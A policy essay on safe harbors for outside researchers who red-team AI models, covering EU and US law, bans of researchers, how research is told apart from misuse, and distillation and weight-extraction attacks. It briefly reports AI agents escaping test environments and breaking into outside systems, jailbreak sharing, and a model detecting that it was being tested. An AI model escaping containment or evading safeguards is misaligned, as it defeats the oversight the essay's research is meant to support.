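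The main weakness is that the company chooses these evaluators, though it must publish its criteria. The promise most naturally covers people given access under the Code, so an artist or doctoral student with an ordinary account would struggle to rely on it. The subject matter is also narrow. The risks that every signatory must assess are biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Companies must consider other risks too, but the team with the self-harm study would first have to persuade a company that the topic was a systemic risk.

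Enforcement is less direct than under a contract. An evaluator who lost an account could report it to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, but has no agreement with the company to sue on. A company caught retaliating would find it harder to use the Code to show that it was meeting its legal duties, although breaking the Code isn't automatically an offense and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A promise made under the Code therefore carries more weight than a statement on a website, even though the company signed up voluntarily.

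### What American states and Congress have done

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved before a release, though the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. A researcher who finds a critical safety incident can report it to the state, as any member of the public can, but the law doesn't protect the testing that revealed it.

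Disclose.io reviewed ten measures in seven states as they stood in August 2026, four of which had become law. None contained a safe harbor for good-faith security research. The review mostly concerns people who use AI models to test other systems, but it also found that where the measures mention "good faith", they mean statements by developers or whistleblowing by employees, and never independent testing. The measures with something to say about outsiders, and the first federal bill, compare as follows:

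| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Terms that concern outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The public can report critical safety incidents |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Enacted, effective October 2026 | Authorized testing falls outside the definition of a cyberattack |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 2027 | Accredited universities doing academic research are free of developers' duties |
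| New York S 10373 | In committee | Developers must hire verifiers with access to unredacted material, state-accredited from 2029 |
| Massachusetts S 3228 | In conference | Independent evaluation of each catastrophic risk at least every 120 days |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | No provision for security research |

The New York and Massachusetts bills would create work for professional evaluators but would not benefit freelance testers. The bills might also make professional evaluators harder to dismiss, since a company that removed one would need another to comply.

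Disclose.io also argues that such laws could make independent research harder. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to block any request that looks like hacking. NIST's draft acknowledges that security research and misuse "may not be easily distinguished" without more context. The thresholds in these laws are typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No ordinary study comes near them, but companies filter requests according to what a model could do in the worst case.

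The argument is plausible, but disclose.io labels it an inference, and companies were blocking such requests before most of these laws existed. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts to analyze the attack, so its staff had to use an open-weight model on their own computers.

Disclose.io wants each bill to include a sentence stating that nothing in the bill requires a developer to restrict or monitor good-faith security research on systems the user is authorized to test. A company's lawyers could cite that sentence if an auditor asked why the company had let suspicious requests through. It would help someone who uses a chatbot to examine a hospital's network with the hospital's consent. A researcher who wants to test the chatbot itself would need a second sentence, because the developer may not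 have authorized that test.

In Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covered. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that by December 4 the sponsor had revised the bill so that it would not override stronger state laws. The article also describes two other major proposals: the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators would have the legal authority that METR and Apollo lack, and a company could not remove them over an embarrassing report, but their presence would not stop it from closing a professor's account.

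### The reply in favor of voluntary terms

People who prefer voluntary terms can point out that they take effect sooner than legal protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model behavior in January 2024, before the researchers had published their proposal. The request for a copyright exemption took about a year and was refused. Researchers can't get a new exemption before October 2027, and companies will have released and replaced several generations of models by then.

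Companies can also revise voluntary terms when the technology changes. In July 2026, Anthropic's models escaped from test environments and broke into the systems of three outside organizations. *Policy Pulse* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic then required outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened environment, with no internet access by default. Legislators writing a statute in 2024 would hardly have anticipated that problem, and a guarantee of access without exceptions might have prevented a sensible pause.

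The same episode, however, illustrates the case for legislation. Anthropic alone decided when outside testing would stop and on what terms it would resume. Its reasons were good, but it could have done the same for bad ones. A law could allow emergency pauses but require companies to explain them and end them within a fixed time.

A company can also offer the same contract to researchers in Texas, Germany and India, while legislation differs from place to place and can be very narrow. In July 2026, Latvia's Ministry of Defence proposed letting researchers look for flaws in the systems of essential services and critical infrastructure, and access data only as far as that required, according to another issue of *Policy Pulse*. A chatbot company would be covered only if it fell into one of those categories. In Britain, the defense that reformers had proposed for security researchers would have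 covered only about 300 of 69,600 people, by *Policy Pulse*'s June count. A generous contract would help most researchers more than that defense. But it would waive only the company's own claims, so the researcher in Germany could still be prosecuted there.

Company rules and legal protections can be combined. The EU's Code lets each company write its own disclosure procedure but limits how long the company can delay publication. An American statute could similarly leave the technical rules for testing to companies but forbid them to sue people who followed those rules or suspend their accounts.

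A law that only made existing promises binding could leave researchers with fewer protections than they have now. Companies currently risk little by publishing a safe harbor, because they can withdraw it. If Congress made the promises hard to withdraw but kept them voluntary, cautious company lawyers might well advise against making any. To prevent this, the law would also have to set minimum protections that every large developer must offer.

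## What evidence there is that researchers are punished or deterred

A law guaranteeing researchers minimum protections would be worth its drawbacks only if companies punish good-faith testing, or if researchers avoid useful tests because they expect punishment. Both seem to happen. At least two people lost Midjourney accounts soon after publicizing flaws in its image generator, and some research teams have shrunk a study or left models out of it because of companies' rules. But nobody has measured how common either is, and in the cases described below, no AI developer sued a researcher for testing its model.

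### The 2024 survey of seven developers

The most systematic evidence is the survey that Longpre and colleagues published with their safe harbor proposal. They read the public policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere for each company's main model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. They recorded whether researchers could get deeper access than ordinary users, whether the company paid for reports of security flaws, and whether it promised testers any legal protection. They also checked how openly the company enforced its usage policy. A company could meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

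| Criterion | Number of companies | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Full legal protection for research on model behavior | 0 | None |
| Some legal protection or exemption for testers | 4 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere |
| A detailed account of how the company enforces its usage policy | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Some justification to users for enforcement | 2 | Google, Inflection |
| A way to appeal against enforcement | 3 | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney |

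Google and Inflection got only partial credit for justification. When they blocked a prompt, they gave some explanation but did not say specifically what was wrong with the prompt.

These counts are out of date because the companies have since replaced the models and OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their policies. The scoring also involved some judgment. The 2024 survey gave Google no credit for a safe harbor, but a year later Klyman and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, listed Google among the companies that offer legal protection for security research.

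A bigger limitation is that the survey covered companies' written policies and not what they did. All three companies with an appeals process were among the four that had reportedly suspended researchers. Seven companies are too few to support a conclusion, and a company that closes many accounts may have more need of an appeals process. Still, an appeals process was not a reliable sign that a company rarely suspended researchers, since Midjourney had one and suspended them most often.

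### Suspensions and legal threats

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, since someone who wants an account back has good reason to keep quiet. As a result, outsiders can't tell how many people lost accounts, what they had typed, or whether the companies later reinstated the accounts.

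The cases in which the people involved are named come from Midjourney. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that its image generator would produce close copies of scenes from well-known films with almost no effort. Gary Marcus, who wrote with Southen about the problem, says that Midjourney retaliated the same day. Southen opened new accounts, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation.

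Longpre and colleagues add that Midjourney changed its terms to threaten people who did such research. The new terms warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright at Midjourney's expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Read literally, this may well not apply to a researcher who publishes a few images as evidence, but an artist without a lawyer might not want to rely on that reading.

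Tim Boucher, another Midjourney user, came across a way to produce nude images while asking for pictures of a "dystopian resort". A news site reported the flaw, and Boucher told The Daily Dot that Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours later. Boucher presumes the article caused the ban.

The timing in both cases suggests that Midjourney reacted to the publicity. A more innocent explanation is that the company learned from the publicity that these users had broken its rules. Telling which is right would require knowing whether Midjourney also banned users who had made similar images and told nobody. The distinction would matter less under the 2024 proposal, because a company would have to justify either kind of ban to someone else.

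Southen's case is easy to count more than once. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) quotes a description of an unnamed researcher's case, and the details match Southen's. At the U.S. Copyright Office hearing in April 2024, Longpre testified that co-authors had lost Midjourney accounts, and the money they had paid for them, while testing the model. Southen was one of Longpre's co-authors, so this testimony may partly describe the same bans.

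The best-known legal threat arose in OpenAI's defense against a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to get those examples. Klyman and colleagues cite this as a sign that researchers face real legal risks.

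OpenAI's hacking argument is weak evidence of a threat to ordinary researchers. OpenAI was defending itself against a company that had gathered outputs in order to sue, and it did not bring a hacking claim. The argument also failed to stop the lawsuit, since the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead in 2025. Still, anyone planning to test whether a chatbot copies books or newspapers could reasonably worry that OpenAI described forbidden prompting as hacking in a court filing.

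Clear cases from 2025 and 2026 are harder to find. In December 2025, Reddit closed a forum with more than 229,000 users who shared ways around AI safety filters, and X changed its rules to penalize jailbreaking, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Many of the forum's members presumably wanted the forbidden answers, not to report flaws, so the closure was not a reprisal against research. However, researchers who collected jailbreaks there lost a useful source.

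In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers questioned that explanation and, according to The News International's *Fired OpenAI researchers warn of ‘suspicious’ dismissals after AI safety warnings* (2026), also doubted OpenAI's willingness to work with independent safety organizations. Neither safe harbor would have covered them, because they were employees. But embedded evaluators depend on employees who speak frankly, and a dispute like this could make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell outsiders.

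Companies may now have more reason to fear jailbreak reports than they did in 2024. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, the US government imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026, partly because of a report that users could get around their safeguards. The report helped take Anthropic's best models off the market for weeks, a more serious consequence than the embarrassment Southen's findings caused Midjourney. There is no sign that Anthropic punished anyone for the report.

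### What happened to researchers who studied social media

Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to avoid repeating the history of social media, where there is better evidence of reprisals. Researchers at New York University ran Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in 2020 that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. It said a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy. A commission official then publicly told Facebook that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research.

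Facebook disrupted the team's research without having to sue. Closing the accounts also cut the team off from tools it was using for other studies, including work on misinformation. AI companies have the same power over a laboratory that runs several projects through one account.

In July 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and that it had obtained other data without authorization. X didn't claim that the reports were false, but it wanted compensation for losing advertisers. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

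In August 2024, however, a Texas judge refused to dismiss X's suit against Media Matters, a group that had reported on ads appearing next to pro-Nazi posts. By then Media Matters had already laid off staff, which it blamed on the cost of its legal battles. A lawsuit can therefore do a lot of damage before any court rules on the merits. A graduate student would run out of money much sooner than an established organization.

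In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academics and other researchers for Reuters. They reported 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Most respondents feared that X might sue them.

Ars Technica overstated the survey's findings in its headline, which said that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit. The survey counted projects, not researchers, and some may have stopped because X ended free access to its data that year and charged prices that most academics couldn't pay. A promise not to sue would not have helped a project that stopped because the data cost too much. The survey is still better evidence than anyone has collected about AI, because it at least counts the studies that researchers gave up.

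The pattern extends beyond social media. NTIA (2024), the US telecommunications agency, told the Copyright Office that its past proceedings contained many examples of companies misusing technical controls, including software vendors that resisted research into flaws in their products.

### Whether researchers avoid testing some models

Studies that were never started leave no record, so the best evidence of deterrence comes from researchers who mentioned in passing that they had limited their work. In a 2024 paper on automated jailbreaking, Deng and colleagues said they kept one experiment small because of the rate limit and the risk that repeated jailbreaking would get their accounts suspended. The remark is more credible because they made it to explain a weakness in their method, not to argue for a safe harbor. It doesn't show how much larger the experiment would have been under the rate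 limit alone.

In a more recent case, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how the wording of red teamers' instructions changes the flaws that a test finds. They asked several companies for permission to attack their proprietary models. None replied, so *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* covers only five models with downloadable weights, tested with 22,500 automated attacks. Four of the nine authors worked at Google, so the request can't have looked like it came from unknown hackers.

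The team did have authorized access to one company's proprietary model. It resisted attacks better than the downloadable models, but the wording of the instructions had much the same effect on it. The companies' silence therefore probably didn't change the main finding, but it meant nobody learned how the other companies' products would have done. Feffer and colleagues chose their models partly for practical reasons, such as whether they would run on the available hardware, but they say plainly that they left the proprietary ones out for lack of permission.

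At the 2024 copyright hearing, Longpre testified that he and other researchers at MIT had considered testing OpenAI's systems. They read the terms and emailed the company, but nobody answered, and they still worried about liability. Morgan Reed, who represented app developers, replied that better communication within the industry could probably solve such problems faster than government could. Longpre thought this unrealistic, since a company might have only one or two people to answer thousands of researchers. The unanswered requests in 2026 suggest that he was right.

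Another opponent, Steven Englund, who represented film studios and record companies, understood Longpre to mean that MIT had dropped the project, but the transcript doesn't show that. Longpre described "lingering concerns", which could mean anything from an abandoned study to a few weeks of worry. Englund also objected that researchers feared the terms of service, not section 1201. If anything, that objection supports the case for a company waiver.

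Fear may also stop people from reporting flaws they have already found. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne testified that when a customer hires its researchers to test a product, they sometimes find a problem in the underlying model, which belongs to a different company. That company hasn't authorized the test, and Cohen said there had been some concern about whether to report such problems. She did not say how many flaws, if any, went unreported.

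The 350 signatures on the open letter that accompanied the 2024 proposal show that many people wanted protection, but they are weaker evidence of deterrence than the letter's supporters suggested. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers told the Copyright Office that the signatures demonstrated "broad marketplace concern", although people could sign without having tested a model, and nobody asked the signers whether they had given up a project.

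### How far to trust the accounts

Longpre and colleagues' informal sample left out anyone who had been deterred from the start, so they may have underestimated deterrence. But they may also have heard about an unusual number of suspensions, because researchers who have lost an account are more likely than most to join a campaign for safe harbors.

The authors also report that enforcement was often lax, particularly at OpenAI. Their paper cites dozens of studies that bypassed the safeguards of proprietary models, and many of those teams evidently kept working. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 published red teaming exercises and methods in 2026, so usage policies have not stopped the field from growing. Those numbers don't measure how many more studies researchers would have done under better rules, or on which models.

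Lax enforcement may not reassure researchers much. A company that ignores most violations can still punish the ones that embarrass it, and a researcher can't predict which those will be. Longpre and colleagues say that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try a kind of test, then copy whatever seemed safe. If so, one well-publicized ban could discourage many people, and a few unpunished studies could encourage just as many.

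Researchers also favored Meta's downloadable Llama models, but only partly because they feared losing an account. Such models are also easier to study in other ways.

On balance, the evidence justifies the cheaper commitments. A promise not to sue costs a company little, so a few credible cases of fear among researchers are enough to support it. An appeals process with independent reviewers would cost more, and a company could fairly ask how many researchers would use it. The Midjourney bans and the limits that researchers have reported suggest that some would, but don't show how many.

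### What a better study would measure

A better survey would sample from everyone who had recently published research on AI models, including people who had never attacked one. It would ask about particular projects rather than general feelings: which tests respondents had planned, which they had dropped, reduced or moved to another model, and why. Journalists and artists would need a separate sample, because many of them don't publish in academic journals.

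The reasons researchers drop tests matter as much as the number they drop. Suppose researchers had planned 400 tests of proprietary models and dropped 60 of them (15%), 45 because of cost and 15 because they feared a ban or a lawsuit. Safe harbors could have saved at most those last 15, or just under 4% of the planned tests. University lawyers and ethics boards could help check researchers' answers, since they may have records of studies they refused to approve.

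Companies also hold evidence, and could report how many accounts they had suspended during declared research, how long each suspension lasted and how many they reversed. They would have to separate people who test a model from people who use it as a tool. In 2026 Anthropic cut off researchers who had hidden their location and the purpose of their biological work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic didn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon, but they weren't evaluating Claude, so counting them would exaggerate the danger to evaluators. OpenAI's warnings to users who probed its models' hidden reasoning would be harder to classify, because the company was also worried about copying.

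To detect retaliation, an auditor could compare the suspension rate of critics with that of users who sent similar prompts but published nothing. If a company suspended 30 of 100 critics and 5 of 100 comparable users, its usage policy alone would not explain the difference. The auditor would also need the dates, to see whether the suspensions followed the prompts or the press coverage.

Researchers could estimate the effect of a safe harbor without any company's help. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model behavior in January 2024, while Google offered none, according to the 2024 survey. Among papers that used each company's models, researchers could compare the share that tried to break the models' safeguards before and after that date. Using shares instead of totals would allow for changes in the models' popularity. If the share rose for OpenAI and not for Google, the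 protection probably made a difference.

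## How to tell research from misuse and from copying

A safe harbor protects only good-faith research, so someone must decide which research qualifies. AI companies have mostly kept that decision for themselves, though they are not neutral judges of work that may embarrass them. Researchers cannot be the final judges of their own motives either. A court would be more impartial but would usually rule long after the study had ended.

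Research is often difficult to tell from misuse or copying. A researcher who asks for forbidden answers looks much like someone who wants to use them, and a researcher who collects thousands of answers can look like a competitor copying the model.

### Who judges good faith

In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both promised not to sue security researchers who acted in good faith, but each company reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith" (quoted in Longpre et al.).

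Neither company's policy explains the clause, but it is probably there because a company makes the promise before it knows who will rely on it. One of those people may copy customer records and demand money for keeping quiet. If good faith were open to argument, that person could claim to be a researcher and drag out the company's lawsuit for months.

The risk of extortion is a weak justification for company discretion, because a company can simply forbid extortion. Anthropic's disclosure policy denies protection to anyone whose report involves extortion or threats, and a court could easily check whether a researcher had demanded money. Discretion changes the outcome only when the company can't show that the researcher broke a rule, and a researcher who has broken no rule deserves protection.

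Longpre and colleagues object that the clause leaves companies "clear ways to stifle and deter good faith research". Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot exposes customers' conversations, reports it the same day, waits for the fix and then publishes. If the press coverage is bad, the company could still decide that the researcher acted in bad faith. Even if it never does, a university lawyer who reads the policy beforehand can't say that the work is protected. American courts often require a company to use its discretion under a contract honestly. That requirement might defeat an obvious pretext, but the word "sole" makes the argument harder, and the researcher would have to make it as a defendant.

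Both companies still have such clauses, with some qualifications. Under its disclosure policy of February 2025 and its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic will "generally presume" good faith if researchers follow the policy and meet a list of conditions. For example, they must test only to find and report vulnerabilities, and go no further than they need to prove that one exists. If the policy changes, the 2026 rules still apply the old version to flaws reported before the change. Researchers can cite these terms in a dispute, but "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the safe harbor still depends on Anthropic's "sole determination".

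Meta's *Terms & conditions* for its bug bounty authorize security testing of the listed products under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that authorization doesn't depend on Meta's later opinion of the researcher. A researcher who stayed within the rules would therefore have a good defense to a hacking claim even if Meta disliked the report. Meta also promises not to sue or complain to the police, but only if it "determines in its sole discretion" that the researcher has complied "in all respects", so a researcher could lose that protection over a trivial breach. Meta adds that it won't sue over "clear accidental or good faith violations", and doesn't mention its discretion there.

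Such clauses also appear outside AI. GitHub, which hosts software projects, reserves the sole right to judge whether researchers in its bug bounty program acted in good faith, and it gives them strong credit for asking before doing something questionable.

Deleting the clauses that give the company discretion would help security researchers but not the university team that tests a chatbot's answers about self-harm. Anthropic's rules would still exclude harmful content, and Meta's would still cover only privacy and security problems.

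A company's discretion over rewards is also much less troubling than its discretion over lawsuits. Anthropic uses its "sole criteria and discretion" to decide which jailbreaks earn a reward in its model safety bounty, but a tester who is denied one only misses out on a payment.

A company could presume good faith, as Anthropic does, but without reserving discretion, and promise to name the rule a researcher broke before withdrawing protection. HackerOne's reference to common research practices comes close, because a court could apply that standard without relying on the company's opinion.

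### Whether misusers could hide behind a safe harbor

Companies worry that people with bad intentions will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on a person's conduct, which is examined afterwards. This answer works for lawsuits. A promise not to sue researchers does not cover a fraudster who reported nothing to the company and had no study plan, so the company can still sue that person.

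A more careful misuser could report a flaw as cover. They might extract dangerous instructions, tell the company how they did it, and secretly keep the instructions. To the company, their conduct would look the same as a researcher's. But without a safe harbor, the company would have no better evidence against them, and it would probably not have received the report.

The reply is much weaker for account suspensions, because a company can't wait until the study is over to decide whether to suspend an account. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the challenge is to tell researchers from misusers "without notable costs to developers".

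False claims to be a researcher could far outnumber true ones, even if few people make them. In a hypothetical case, a company's automated systems flag 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to good-faith researchers. If all 100 tell the company they are researchers, and 1% of the other 99,900 account holders claim the same, the company receives 999 false claims and 100 true ones, so only about 9% of the claims are true.

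Now suppose the company accepts a claim only if a recognized institution has backed the project and the researchers filed their plan in advance, as in the procedure Longpre and colleagues sketch. If this pre-registration stops 99 in 100 false claims and every researcher registers, about 91% of the remaining claims are true.

| | Anyone can claim | Institutional pre-registration |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 100 | 100 |
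| False claims | 999 | About 10 |
| Share of claims that are true | About 9% | About 91% |

Whether 9% is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the company spares everyone who claims to be a researcher, it spares about ten misusers for each researcher, which is worthwhile only if sparing a misuser does less than a tenth of the harm of suspending a researcher. With pre-registration, the company spares ten researchers for each misuser, so the policy is worthwhile as long as sparing a misuser does less than ten times the harm of suspending a researcher.

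The company could probably accept every claim to be testing for biased career advice, since someone who lies about it gains very little. But even ten false claims could be far too many for a test that asks how to make a pathogen. A single rule for all research would therefore be too strict for the first study or too loose for the second.

The example also assumes that people don't change their behavior, but a well-publicized exemption would attract more false claims. If 10% of the other account holders claimed to be researchers, there would be 9,990 false claims. About 100 would get past pre-registration, and only half of the accepted claims would be true.

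Having employees read the claims would take less work than the percentages suggest. At half an hour each, the 1,099 claims in the first case would take about 550 hours, or two weeks for a team of seven. A large AI company can afford that. While it reviews a claim, the company could block only the flagged topic on the account. A researcher could then continue with other projects, and a misuser would gain little from the delay.

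### The price of requiring an institution

Institutional pre-registration works by excluding people who have no institution. Suppose that 30 of the 100 researchers are freelance journalists, artists or hobbyists. The company would protect the other 70 and accept about 10 false claims, so about 88% of accepted claims would be true. If it published only that figure, its system would look excellent, even though it had excluded 30% of the researchers the safe harbor was meant to protect.

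The loss would be greater than it looks from the number alone, because outsiders often test things that institutions overlook. Reid Southen, the artist who showed that Midjourney copied film scenes, would have been one of the 30.

Longpre and colleagues soften the requirement by suggesting that recognized institutions include nonprofits with a good research record, such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. A nonprofit could vouch for a freelance tester as a university does for a student. But it would have to answer for that person's conduct, and a small organization might not want to risk its own access for a stranger. Companies could also recognize a tester's record of valid reports, as bug bounty platforms do, though that wouldn't help someone making a first report.

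### Why evaluation can look like copying

A company might trust a researcher not to misuse a model's answers but still worry that the researcher will use them to train another model, a practice called distillation. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that the term "simply means prompting an AI model to generate outputs" that can serve as another model's training data. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distill those models without permission.

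In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies as having extracted billions of tokens from American models. Both documents also call distillation a legitimate technique.

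Those campaigns were very large in total, but they averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, based on Anthropic's figures. The self-harm team planned to send 5,000 prompts from a single account, more than seven times that average. A company that looked only at volume per account would find the university team more suspicious than a typical account in the distillation network.

Evaluators and distillers also work in similar ways. Both write programs that send prompts and save every answer, and both may ask the model to explain its reasoning. The three agencies warn that distillers use intermediary services that hide who sent a request, but researchers also use such services because they make it easy to test several companies' models at once.

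How much research resembles distillation depends on the kind of study. The self-harm team words each scenario in 50 ways and looks for bad answers, which would make poor training data. A benchmark of 10,000 questions in mathematics, programming and biology looks far more like distillation, because a distiller wants good answers on many subjects. If the researchers publish all the answers so that others can check their work, they also give distillers a free dataset.

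IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by the intent to extract a model's capabilities in breach of the provider's terms. That definition is sensible for a court but hard for a company to apply, because its logs record only the prompts, and the training happens later on someone else's computers. Signs of concealment are more useful, such as fake identities or thousands of linked accounts that divide up one set of questions. An evaluator who uses one account under a real name shows neither sign.

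Some researchers do distill, however. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that most startups and research groups with modest resources have very likely distilled to some extent from Claude, GPT or Gemini models, and that the real problem with the Chinese campaigns was how they got the data. If that is right, a company can't assume that a university account is used only to evaluate its model, because the same laboratory may test a chatbot's safety and also train a small model on its answers.

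### What HackerOne's exclusion permits

HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research lists examples of conduct that may not count as good faith. One is copying an AI system, whether through reverse engineering, training or some other method, in order to offer a rival product.

The exclusion depends on what the researcher makes, so it doesn't limit the number of prompts. A team could send 100,000 prompts, store the answers and publish statistics about them. It could probably also train a small model on the answers to test whether copying preserves dangerous abilities, as long as it used the results mainly to improve safety. A startup that did the same training to sell a cheaper chatbot would not be protected, even if it also reported a few flaws.

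The wording is less clear for cases that fall between these. Suppose the university team releases its small model for others to download, and a company builds a product on it. The team has made a competing product easier to create without creating one itself. Or suppose a safety company trains a filter on a chatbot's answers and sells it to businesses that might otherwise have bought the chatbot developer's own filter. HackerOne tells researchers to ask before doing anything that might be inconsistent with the policy, and asking would be wise in both cases.

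A rival company's employee could also qualify, because the exclusion does not mention the researcher's employer. If OpenAI adopted HackerOne's text, a Google engineer could test an OpenAI model and report its flaws, but could not use the test to help build the next Gemini model.

### How the 2026 defenses affect researchers

Companies have tightened their defenses against distillation since the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had left distillers with around 90 to 99 percent less data. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paper in which OpenAI said it had banned up to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, sometimes closing whole networks at once.

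Banning a whole network of accounts makes sense against someone who distills a model through thousands of them. But if members of a university laboratory share an internet connection and a payment card, the whole group could lose access because one student's experiment looked suspicious. The report includes no such case, but a company that bans accounts in bulk should expect some mistaken bans and needs a quick way to reverse them.

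Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that look for distillation, wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). At that rate, a study of 5,000 prompts would lose at most five answers, but researchers would probably lose more because their prompts are unusual. An evaluator who asks a model to reveal its reasoning on every question could lose hundreds. The gaps would also bias the results, since the blocked questions would differ from the rest. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic may still charge for blocked requests.

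Congress may add penalties. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026, would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that copy American models (CNAS, 2026). The Center for Data Innovation warns that badly drafted measures could "inadvertently criminalize standard academic benchmarking". The risk seems small for an American professor, because the bill targets foreign companies. It could be greater for a researcher in China, or for an American who shares a dataset with one. An explicit exception for evaluation and published research would remove most of the doubt.

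*Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, aims to raise awareness of the problem "without discouraging legitimate uses". But every company has a reason to tighten its rules when its competitors do. In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were turning to Gemini because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to copy. If Google responds with bans of its own, they may hurt researchers more than its competitors' bans do, since the 2024 survey found that Google offered researchers no legal protection and no way to appeal.

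### OpenAI's warnings about o1

Researchers ran into this conflict well before the 2026 campaigns. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that wrote out its reasoning at length before it answered. ChatGPT showed users only a summary of this reasoning. Within days, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was emailing users who tried to see the rest, telling them to stop and warning that they could lose access to the model. Some users believed that mentioning the model's "reasoning trace" had been enough to trigger a warning.

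Marco Figueroa, who managed bug bounties for generative AI at Mozilla, received one of the emails and complained that it hindered red teaming meant to make the model safer. OpenAI had said it hid the text because of user experience, competitive advantage and its plans to monitor the model's reasoning.

The commercial worry was reasonable. In an experiment that 新智元 describes, OpenAI trained copies of one small model on material from a stronger model. Copies trained on the stronger model's full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than copies trained only on its summaries and final answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a real operation to extract this kind of hidden reasoning. The company had first observed the operation in July.

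But safety researchers also want the reasoning text, because it can show that a model suspects it is being tested, as Apollo found with GPT-5.5, or that it reached a harmless answer through worrying reasoning. Apollo could read the reasoning because OpenAI gave it access. Figueroa had only an ordinary account, and OpenAI did not obviously distinguish in its emails between a bounty manager and a copyist.

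People who find such leaks now have a better option, because OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty may pay them for reporting one. The company still needs to make sure its automated systems don't close a tester's account before the tester can send the report.

### An extraction study that the companies accepted

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), by Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues, shows how researchers can study model copying without engaging in it. The team spent less than $20 to recover one layer of the weights of two small OpenAI models through the company's public API. Proprietary developers keep their weights secret, so the experiment could easily have looked like theft.

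The researchers first told every company whose service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting weights from its models, checked the result with the company and then deleted the data. They published only after OpenAI and Google had changed their services to make the attack harder. At OpenAI's request, they left out a number describing the internal size of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

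Many of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so a rule based on identity would probably have excluded them. But their conduct was hard to fault. They told OpenAI what they were doing, took only what they needed to prove the point, and kept nothing that could help build a product. This is good evidence for judging researchers by their conduct.

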